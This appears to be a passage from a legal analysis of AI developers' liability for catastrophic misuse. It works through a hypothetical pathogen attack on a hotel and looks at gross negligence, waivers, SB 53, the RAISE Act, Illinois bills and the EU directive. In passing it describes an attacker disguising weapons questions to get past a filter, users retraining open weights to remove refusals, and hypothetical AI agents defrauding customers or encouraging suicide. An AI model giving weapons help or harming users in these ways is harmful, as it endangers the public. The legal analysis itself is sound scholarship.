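A court could also examine the model itself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using an AI system's safety architecture, meaning its built-in limits and protections, as a stand-in for the standard of care. This would help where there is little documentation, but less so in New York, because a filter's design does not show whether anyone knew it was weak.

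### Industry custom

Developers sometimes defend omitting a precaution by saying that nobody else takes it. The leading case on that defence is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by Learned Hand in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

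*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) uses the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force. If courts ask what is reasonable and not merely what is common, a claimant can rely on standards such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the U.S. standards agency, even though no law requires developers to follow it.

That argument works better for ordinary negligence than for gross negligence. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury can decide that every developer's filters are too weak. But it would be odd to call one developer's filter an extreme departure from the ordinary standard of conduct when every other developer's is just as weak. The guests' families could therefore win against a developer that followed careless industry practice, while the liability cap would probably still limit what the hotel could recover.

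The hotel has a stronger case if the developer skipped a precaution that the leading companies already take. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic first gave a model with strong hacking abilities only to selected organisations, including some that maintain critical infrastructure, and how OpenAI has also restricted access to powerful models. If restricted access becomes normal for models that can help with weapons, a developer that gives everyone access to one will find it harder to argue that it only made an error of judgement.

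### What the California and New York laws add

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned some of these customs into duties. Its main rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Such risks include a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help with a biological weapon and contribute, in a single incident, to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage, a description that would cover the attack on the hotel.

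The words "comply with" matter most for the developer that found the danger and left out the safeguards, because breaking its own framework would now also break the law. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat violating a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute aims to protect victims from the kind of harm that occurred.

The developer would reply that SB 53 is about disclosure. The law's legislative findings partly support each side. The California legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency", but added that safety would also depend on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's AI law uses almost the same words, in the text published by the State Senate.

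A violation of SB 53 could also affect the hotel's contract, because section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids waivers of liability for violations of law. The cyclist injured in Oakland used that section to defeat his release. If a court treated SB 53 as a public safety law like the one in his case, the hotel might escape the cap in its contract by proving a violation, without proving gross negligence. No court appears to have considered this argument.

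SB 53 also creates evidence. According to AGORA's copy, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, and must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and other sensitive passages but must keep the full version for five years. If it changes its framework significantly, for example by relaxing a rule a week before release, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

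However, each developer decides most of what its framework contains. If a developer promises strong safeguards and falls short, the hotel has a clear violation to prove, but a developer that promised only "appropriate measures" may have violated nothing. That developer would still have to meet the ordinary standard of care, and the hotel could use competitors' more specific frameworks to show what that standard is.

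New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law closely follows California's SB 53, but developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That is small compared with the sixty deaths and the $8 million cleaning bill, so in a case like this one the law would probably matter more for the records it produces than for its fines.

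### Outside assessors and auditors

California and New York don't leave testing entirely to the developer, but neither state requires a full independent audit. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version of New York's RAISE Act dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits.

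Some developers agreed to more outside scrutiny in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of an Anthropic employee. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

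A favourable report from assessors like these would be strong evidence against gross negligence, provided they had looked for the capability that caused the harm. An unfavourable one would be worse for the developer than an internal warning, because managers could not easily dismiss it as one employee's opinion. The hotel's lawyers would want to know who controlled the report. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

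They would also ask how independent the assessors were. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of frontier developers founded and staff many of the leading testing organisations. Some of these people probably still hold shares in the developers, and their organisations have depended on the developers for access to models. These ties make the assessors' approval weaker evidence that a developer took care, and they make it harder for injured people to find expert witnesses willing to testify against a developer.

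### The duty to strangers, and the criminal in between

The hypothetical has so far assumed that the developer owed the victims the general duty of care, but courts make exceptions to that duty, especially where a criminal directly caused the harm.

The closest precedent for the families is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from a death in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory that keeps anthrax owes the public a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A developer would answer that anthrax has no everyday uses, whereas its model writes emails and books hotel rooms for millions of people, so guns are a better comparison. New York's highest court decided in 2001 that handgun manufacturers owed people shot with illegally obtained weapons no duty of care in marketing and distributing their guns. The anthrax comparison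 seems better where the developer knew of the specific capability and could have blocked it without affecting the model's everyday uses.

A contagious pathogen would also raise the question of how far the developer's duty extends. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a worker allegedly caught COVID-19 on the job and gave it to his wife. The California Supreme Court held that the employer owed her no duty, even though her infection was foreseeable, because of the burden that so much liability would place on the community. A developer could likewise argue that it owed a duty only to the guests who breathed in the pathogen, not to the people they infected. Those people's families could reply that an employer cannot stop a pandemic, but the developer could have prevented this outbreak.

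If the developer owed a duty, the attacker's crime would probably not excuse it. Under section 449 of the Second Restatement of Torts, a criminal act does not prevent the defendant from being liable if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. The only reason to block weapons advice is that somebody might use it to build a weapon, and the developer probably named that danger in its framework.

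### Whether the model made the difference

The hypothetical also assumed that the attacker needed the model. In a real case, the developer would argue that the attacker could have learned the same things from textbooks or a competitor's model.

Suppose that, of every 100 untrained people who try to make the pathogen, two succeed without the model and six succeed with it. Four of those six successes would not have happened without the model, so there is a 67% chance that it made the difference in this attack, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". If four would have succeeded without it, the chance is only 33%, and the claim fails. A claimant who has only these figures must therefore show that the model more than doubled the chance of success. Courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about toxic chemicals.

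Some of the best evidence on this could come from trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model. The results might help or hurt a developer that ran such trials, but without them both sides would have to guess.

The claimants must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If the developer left out a required filter, the claimants must show that the filter would probably have stopped this man. If the developer never tested the model, they must show that a test would have found the capability and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI models are too opaque for victims to prove this, and that developers should therefore be liable even if they were careful.

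Ramakrishnan answers that courts already relax the rules on causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. In a 1998 case about a drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool with nobody watching. The motel had provided neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have witnessed what happened.

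A developer that failed to monitor dangerous use would be in a similar position, since monitoring might have stopped the attacker and would have recorded the model's answers to him. But courts relax these rules case by case, and a judge could refuse if there is no evidence that the attacker used the developer's model.

### Losses without injury or damage

Negligence law usually does not compensate strangers for purely economic losses, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or damage to their own property. The hotel can claim for the contaminated building and, subject to its contract, for bookings lost while it was closed. The restaurant across the street may lose just as much business because people are avoiding the area, but it will probably recover nothing if the pathogen did not reach its premises.

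The highest courts of both states have applied this rule to large accidents. New York's ruled in 2001 on shops that had to close after part of a Manhattan building collapsed. California's ruled in 2019 on businesses near Los Angeles that lost customers because of a gas leak. Proving gross negligence would not normally qualify the restaurant for an exception to the rule.

The rule could matter even more after a cyberattack, which can stop thousands of businesses from trading without damaging anything they own.

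### Letting the model's behaviour prove carelessness

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers but thinks courts should extend it in two ways. The first is to cover more economic and emotional harm. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the developer may currently owe that customer no duty of care, because the customer lost only money. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them.

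Ramakrishnan argues that developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour and that they made the agent themselves. He also cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue the fraudster's employer, a bank, for supervising him carelessly. The dissent called the claim a textbook case of pure economic loss, and a judge who agreed would probably reject Ramakrishnan's extension too. His proposal would not help the restaurant, because the model did nothing to the restaurant itself.

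His other proposal, a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", builds on *res ipsa loquitur*, an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that does not usually happen when people are careful. A claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without other evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

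Whether this would help the families depends on what counts as a malfunction. Under one test Ramakrishnan suggests, a model malfunctions if it behaves against the developer's specific intentions, so a model that gave weapons advice after its maker had trained it to refuse has malfunctioned. Under another, a model malfunctions if its behaviour would be a crime if a human did it. If the attacker disguised his questions as ordinary laboratory work, a human adviser who answered them might be innocent, in which case the model did not malfunction under that test.

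Critics of such a rule can argue that it gives claimants less reason to investigate what happened inside the company, and the public often learns about dangerous products from those investigations. Ramakrishnan replies that the prospect of punitive damages will still give claimants a reason to investigate, and that it is unfair to make injured people pay for investigations that benefit everyone else.

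A second objection, which applies particularly to misuse, is that a single failure is weak evidence that the developer was careless. Suppose a careful developer's filter fails on only 1 in 100,000 dangerous requests. If people make a million such requests, about ten will still get through. The inference is more convincing for Ramakrishnan's main examples, such as a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself, because a careful developer should notice a tendency like that before release.

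Ramakrishnan is more cautious about misuse. He thinks developers should sometimes be liable for it, but that judges may need to dismiss many of these claims early so that companies do not withdraw useful features. Even if courts applied the doctrine, it would establish only ordinary negligence. That could help the families even if full tests had missed the danger, but the hotel would still have to prove how far the developer fell short, or what it knew.

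### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that hosts its own model can correct a bad release by adding a filter, closing an account or withdrawing the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and none of these remedies works on those copies.

This raises the probability of harm in Hand's calculation. Suppose a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious attack each month. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the problem after two months, the total chance is about 1 in 5,000. If people can keep using the published weights for five years, it is about 1 in 170, thirty times higher. The developer therefore has reason to spend much more on testing before publishing the weights.

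Publishing a model's weights would also require different tests, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A developer that tested only the version it released might not have tested for the relevant danger. If it relied on refusals it knew users could remove, it released a model with safeguards it knew were weak. If its tests had already shown that the model gave serious help towards making a weapon, publishing the weights would be the clearest case of gross negligence in California and a strong one in New York.

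The developer might argue that it omitted no precaution, because no known safeguard for open weights would have worked. Weil believes that negligence law has no answer to this argument. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because the release itself can be negligent. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a developer that cannot make its weights safe to publish can be negligent for publishing them.

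A developer would have a better defence if publication brought large benefits. Open weights let independent researchers study how a model works and can help people defend computer systems against attack. Ramakrishnan expects that releasing even models with dangerous hacking abilities could sometimes be justified once similar models are widespread. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, since defenders cannot distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update. But if equally capable models can already be downloaded, the developer can also argue that its release made no difference.

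Claimants would find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if he had downloaded it. A hosted model usually leaves logs on the developer's servers, but a downloaded one runs on the attacker's computer. Unless the police recover that computer, the families may never learn which developer's model he used. They could cite *Haft* and argue that a developer that chose to forgo logs should have to disprove causation. A court would be more likely to accept this if the families could narrow the possibilities to a few models.

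SB 53 applies to open weights because its definition of deployment includes letting others copy and modify a model. The New York governor's memorandum on the RAISE Act, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated outsider. That allowance concerns incident reports, so it would not stop a jury from asking whether the developer should have published the weights.

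## Statutes that change what can be waived

When the California Supreme Court refused to enforce the summer camp's release, it suggested that any industry that could not survive without such releases should ask the legislature for help. The rule against waiving gross negligence restricts what people can agree to in a contract, but a legislature can lower or raise the minimum standard of care by statute. California protects a nurse who stops to help at an accident from liability unless the nurse is grossly negligent, even though the injured person never signed a release. In 2026 an Illinois senator proposed a much broader protection for AI developers. Other lawmakers have tried to stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability.

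### Illinois's proposed shield for developers

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) in the Illinois General Assembly. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it met two conditions. It had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model. At release, it had to publish a report on its risk assessments and what it had done about any risks it found.

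The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. It defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It applied if the model caused or materially enabled the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

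A developer could have met the conditions without being very careful. It had to describe its tests and safeguards, but the bill set no standard for how good they had to be. It had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so a developer that stopped watching for dangerous users a week after launch would have kept its protection unless it was reckless. It could skip both conditions if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

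The thresholds also mean that a developer can owe less when more people die. In the hotel example, the attacker killed sixty guests. If nobody else was seriously hurt and property damage stayed below $1 billion, SB 3444 would not have applied, and the families could have sued for ordinary negligence. If the pathogen had killed 120 guests, every family would have had to prove recklessness. If a court would award $5 million for each death, a developer that was careless but not reckless would owe $300 million for sixty deaths and nothing for 120.

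### What a recklessness test would excuse

In California, conduct can be grossly negligent without being reckless if it is extremely careless but unlikely to hurt anyone on a given occasion. SB 3444 would have excused much of this conduct.

A California jury could call it gross negligence if a developer knew its weapons filter was much weaker than its competitors' and did not spend the extra month of work needed to fix it. Under SB 3444, the developer could have answered that it followed its published protocol, which promised a filter and some tests, and that an attack was never highly probable. The families' best reply would have been the Third Restatement's definition of recklessness, which also covers someone who knows of a serious risk and fails to take a precaution that imposes very little burden. The bill did not define "recklessly", so the families' case might have depended on which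 definition an Illinois court chose.

SB 3444 would have required the families to prove recklessness, a higher standard than gross negligence, instead of ordinary negligence. No contract could have imposed that standard on them, because they never accepted the developer's terms. They would have been worse off than a California customer who had signed a full release, because that customer can still sue for gross negligence.

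The families might have challenged the law in court. In 2010 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a statutory cap on some medical malpractice damages, ruling that the legislature had interfered with the judges' role. A ban on most claims arguably interferes more than a cap does, though legislatures have long had the power to change the standard of care.

### The bill's supporters and the law that replaced it

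OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, April 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

Two law professors also criticised it to Munis. Anat Lior said that the law does not usually consider a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for a weak transparency requirement. Recklessness would have been enough to defeat the shield, which weakens Lior's point about intent. Weil's objection is harder to answer, because the major developers already published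 safety frameworks and would have given up little.

The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to a Wired article quoted in Capitol Fax's column *It's just a bill* (2026). The question was broader than SB 3444, which would have left developers liable for smaller harms and for harms they caused recklessly, so the poll probably overstates opposition to the bill.

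OpenAI then changed, or at least clarified, its position. In a May edition of *It's just a bill*, Miller (2026) quotes OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer telling the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state and national safety rules, and had said nothing about the safe harbor. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, the last action recorded by BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service.

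Anthropic had backed a rival bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required large developers to publish and follow safety plans and hire outside auditors, and barred them from releasing a model if doing so "would pose unreasonable catastrophic risk". As introduced, the bill only let the attorney general seek penalties, of up to $1 million from a large developer and $50,000 from a large chatbot provider. It neither created nor removed any right for victims to sue, although Munis reported that it would make developers liable when a model seriously harmed a child.

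According to the newsletter Transformer, which Miller quotes, SB 3261 became SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and only five senators and no House members voted against it, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028.

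The final act requires annual independent audits from 2028 but leaves out the ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk. It creates no private right to sue, so a victim cannot bring a claim just because a developer broke the act. But it preserves every right and remedy victims have under other laws. The families can therefore still sue for ordinary negligence in Illinois, and the state has more ways to learn what a developer did.

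### The nuclear industry's bargain

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for one accident, currently at about $16 billion. The cap applies even to people who never agreed to it, however careless the reactor's operator was. In return, the owner of each large reactor must carry $500 million of insurance, and all the owners must contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more. In the most serious accidents, operators give up several defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, partly because it found this system a fair substitute for the claims that victims might lose. SB 3444 offered no such substitute, since a victim who could not prove recklessness would have received nothing from the developer, and the bill did not require developers to carry insurance.

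### Two American bills against waivers

Two American proposals would have raised the minimum standard of care that a contract must leave in place. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would let individuals, the U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous defects. A developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care. The bill does not list businesses among those who can sue, although the title of its section on developers' liability mentions harm to business.

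Section 201 of the bill would bar developers from using a contract term that "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability" for those claims or related claims under state law. The ban would cover contracts with businesses that use AI, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act confirms that it would also cover contracts with consumers. It would apply even to claims of ordinary negligence.

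Some caps could still be enforceable because of the word "unreasonably". If the pharmacy hospital sued under state law, the developer's $400,000 cap would cover 40% of the hospital's loss, and a court might find that reasonable between two businesses that had negotiated it. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, the photographer who lost her archive could recover only $240 of her $30,000 loss, or 0.8%, and that cap would be much harder to defend.

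The bill's language on forums and procedures could matter even more, because it seems to cover arbitration clauses and class-action waivers. California could not protect AT&T's customers from a class-action waiver because federal arbitration law overrode the state's rule, but Congress can make exceptions to that law. The bill would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm had happened earlier, so developers could not rely on old contracts. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

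The version of California's SB 1047 that the legislature passed in August 2024 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. It would have voided any contract term that sought to "waive, preclude, or burden the enforcement of" liability for violating the bill, or that shifted this liability to customers in exchange for access to a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

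The ban on shifting liability would have stopped developers from using indemnities like the one New York's highest court enforced for Niagara Mohawk, at least for liability under the bill. But only the state could have sued for violations. If the hotel had sued for its own $8 million under ordinary negligence law, the developer could have argued that the ban did not affect its liability cap.

### Europe's directive

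The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive goes further for injured individuals. Under article 15, liability to them cannot be "limited or excluded by a contractual provision or by national law". A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI.

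The European directive of 1985 already contained a similar ban on waivers, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. Because the newer ban also refers to national law, a member state could not protect developers from these claims with a statute like SB 3444.

The directive covers fewer kinds of harm than the AI LEAD Act would. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. If the pharmacy were in France, the patient could claim for injury from the tenfold dose, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the price of its medicines. The photographer could claim for losing her family pictures but not for losing the photographs of her clients' weddings.

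In an attack like the one on the hotel, the guests' families would have to show that the model was less safe than people were entitled to expect. If they succeeded, the attacker's role would not reduce what the developer owed them. In most countries, the developer could still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect a hobbyist who publishes a model but is less likely to protect a company that publishes one to attract business.

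Member states must write the directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to seek compensation from the state instead.

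| | AI LEAD Act | SB 1047 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Not passed | Vetoed | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| Who could sue | Individuals and governments | California's government | Injured individuals |
| Can a contract cap liability? | Only reasonably | No, for violations of the bill | No, towards the injured person |
| Can a developer make a customer reimburse it? | Not expressly prohibited | No, in exchange for access to the model | Yes, if national contract law allows it |

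### When a violation of law cannot be waived

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code already voids waivers of responsibility for a "violation of law, whether willful or negligent", so a California customer may not need a new ban on waivers. The customer could argue that the section applies when a developer violates an AI safety statute, even through ordinary negligence.

The argument would matter most in a case like the hotel's. Suppose an engineer mistakenly left off a weapons filter that the developer's framework required. This is probably ordinary negligence, so the contract would limit the hotel to $200,000. But the developer would also have broken SB 53, which requires it to comply with its framework. If that counts as a violation of law under section 1668, the hotel could claim its full $8 million.

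Two California appeal court decisions support the argument. In *Health Net of California v. Department of Health Services* (2003), a health plan's contract with a state agency ruled out all money damages. The court refused to enforce that term against a claim that the agency had violated the Welfare and Institutions Code. In *Epochal Enterprises v. LF Encinitas Properties* (2024), a commercial tenant had waived any claim for lost profits or consequential damages. The court held that the clause could not protect the landlord from liability for failing to disclose asbestos.

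*Epochal* is the more useful of the two for the hotel. The clause only limited certain damages, as many clauses in AI contracts do, and the court still struck it down. According to Liu, the court also explained that the public interest test from *Tunkl*, the hospital release case, is not an additional requirement for conduct beyond ordinary negligence. The hotel would therefore not have to show that AI models are an essential service. The case also involved a landlord's failure to disclose, which weakens a developer's argument that SB 53 does not count because it is mainly about transparency.

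Several obstacles remain, one of which is that the violation has to be connected to the harm. Failing to disclose asbestos can lead to harm because a tenant who knew about it could have avoided it or refused the lease, but publishing a risk report a week late does not help anyone make a weapon. The hotel would need to rely on a violation such as the missing filter.

The developer could also argue that its cap does not "exempt" it from anything, because the hotel can still collect $200,000. *Health Net* left open whether a partial limit could survive. In *CAZA Drilling v. TEG Oil & Gas* (2006), the oil well case, another appeal court upheld a limit on economic damages, partly because it was not a full exemption. The court also found that the well's owners had not identified a violation that would trigger section 1668. Liu did not overrule *CAZA* for cases like the hotel's. But section 1668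 uses "exempt" for both wilful injury and violations of law, so his broad reading of the word weakens the developer's argument.

A judge might also infer that the legislature did not want private parties to use SB 53 in their own cases, because only California's attorney general can seek its civil penalties. The hotel can answer that it is suing for negligence and using the violation only to defeat the developer's cap. The bicycle rider injured in Oakland used section 1668 similarly against the city's release, but he relied on a duty to keep public property safe, which is much older and more specific than a duty to comply with an AI framework.

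If the argument succeeded, it could also give lawyers a reason to make companies' frameworks vaguer, unless regulators or auditors insisted on detail. A company whose framework promised a specific filter would risk losing its liability cap if it failed to provide one. A statutory duty that applied to every developer, such as SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or SB 3261's ban on unreasonably risky releases, would not have this problem. But it would come close to making all ordinary negligence over catastrophic risks impossible to waive, which may be more than a legislature intends.

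The argument could also extend to other states' laws. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms choose California law for American customers, so a hotel in Chicago might argue that breaking Illinois's act is a "violation of law" under section 1668. The section's wording doesn't limit it to California statutes, but extending the argument this way adds another untested step.

### What Congress might change

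Congress could remove these state duties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would require large developers to address catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

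This displacement of state law by federal law is called pre-emption. A rule with the House draft's wording would probably block enforcement of SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The general rule against waiving gross negligence would probably survive, because it does not target AI and also covers other services, such as summer camps and burglar alarms. The violation-of-law argument would be more vulnerable, because a developer would be unlikely to lose its liability cap for breaking a state law that the state could not enforce.

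Small changes in wording could make pre-emption much broader. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a heart catheter that burst during surgery. A federal statute prevented states from adding safety "requirements" for medical devices that federal regulators had approved. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the duties judges enforce in negligence suits are requirements too, so the patient's claim failed. If Congress used similar language for AI models, people outside the contract could lose their negligence claims, and a customer whose waiver was unenforceable might still have no claim.

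Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of an unsafe model. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text as of September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue for a breach of the new duty.

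Other proposals would expand liability. In early October, Senator Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Six days later, Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reported on Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described the act as draft legislation. After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, they began preparing bills on AI testing, consumer protection and company liability for the new Congress in January, according to a Reuters report summarised in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*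 (2026).

A federal duty of care could strengthen a customer's position even if Congress displaced the state AI laws. Breaching a federal statute is a violation of law, so a California customer could try to use section 1668 against a developer that breached the new duty. Congress could prevent this by making compliance with federal testing rules a complete defence, or by displacing state contract rules that would increase a developer's liability. It could also settle the question in the customer's favour by including a ban on waivers like the one in section 201 of the AI LEAD Act.

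## Whether the rule makes AI companies more careful

Judges who refuse to enforce waivers of gross negligence often argue that a company fully protected from liability would have no reason to take care. How strongly this argument applies to an AI developer depends on who would be hurt, how much the developer could pay, and how likely a court is to find its conduct grossly negligent.

### A $40 million delay

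Suppose a developer is about to release a model that will manage computer systems for a group of banks. The model has a 1% chance of destroying $10 billion worth of the banks' equipment. Delaying the release to work on the problem would cost the developer $40 million and lower the chance to 0.4%, reducing the expected harm from $100 million to $40 million. Skipping the delay is negligent under Learned Hand's formula because the delay costs less than the $60 million of expected harm it would prevent.

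This example assumes that the developer cares only about money, has no insurance and can pay any judgment. If it delays, no court will hold it liable. If it releases the model now and the accident happens, the banks can prove ordinary negligence. They can also prove causation, because there is a 60% chance that the delay would have prevented the accident. If the delay had cut the risk to only 0.6%, that chance would be 40%, the banks' claims would probably fail, and the terms of their contracts would hardly matter.

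The table compares the developer's choice under different contracts. The $5 million cap is the total for all the banks.

| Contract with the banks | Expected cost of releasing now | Cost of delaying | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on liability | $100 million | $40 million | Delay |
| $5 million cap | $50,000 | $40 million | Release now |
| Same cap, with an exception for gross negligence and a 20% chance of that finding | About $20 million | $40 million | Release now |
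| Same cap and exception, with a 60% chance of that finding | About $60 million | $40 million | Delay |

If contracts cannot waive gross negligence, the developer's expected cost of releasing now is about $100 million times the chance that a court would find gross negligence after an accident. The developer therefore delays only if that chance is above about 40%.

The exception might be in the contract, as in OpenAI's business terms, or the banks might have to persuade a court that public policy overrides the cap. In the second case, the banks must prove gross negligence and also convince the court that it removes the cap. If the developer thinks they have a 60% chance of proving gross negligence and, if they do, a 60% chance of removing the cap, it puts their chance of full damages at only 36%, so it releases the model.

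The developer's choice can also depend on which state's law applies. If it had tested too little but received no warning, it might expect a 60% chance of being found grossly negligent in California and a 20% chance in New York, so it would delay under California law but not under New York law. If its own engineers had found the fault and asked for the delay, the chance would probably exceed 40% in both states.

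### Developers that cannot pay

A developer with assets of $2 billion would never choose the delay. It can lose at most $2 billion, so a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $20 million, half the cost of the delay. This is true even if the contract has no cap and a court would be certain to find gross negligence.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) sets out the general theory. A person with $30,000 treats a judgment for $100,000 like one for $30,000, because he loses the same amount either way. The table applies this to the developer's choice, with the cap and the exception in place.

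| Developer's assets | Chance of a gross negligence finding needed to make it delay |
|---|---|
| $10 billion or more | Above 40% |
| $8 billion | Above 50% |
| $5 billion | Above 80% |
| $2 billion | It never delays |

Shavell also found that the problem is less severe when a company can avoid liability by being careful. In the example, the delay removes all the developer's liability, so with no cap, it is worth the $40 million cost to any developer with more than $4 billion in assets. Under strict liability, where the developer must pay even if it was careful, the delay would only reduce its chance of ruin from 1% to 0.4%, so it would choose to delay only if it had more than about $6.7 billion.

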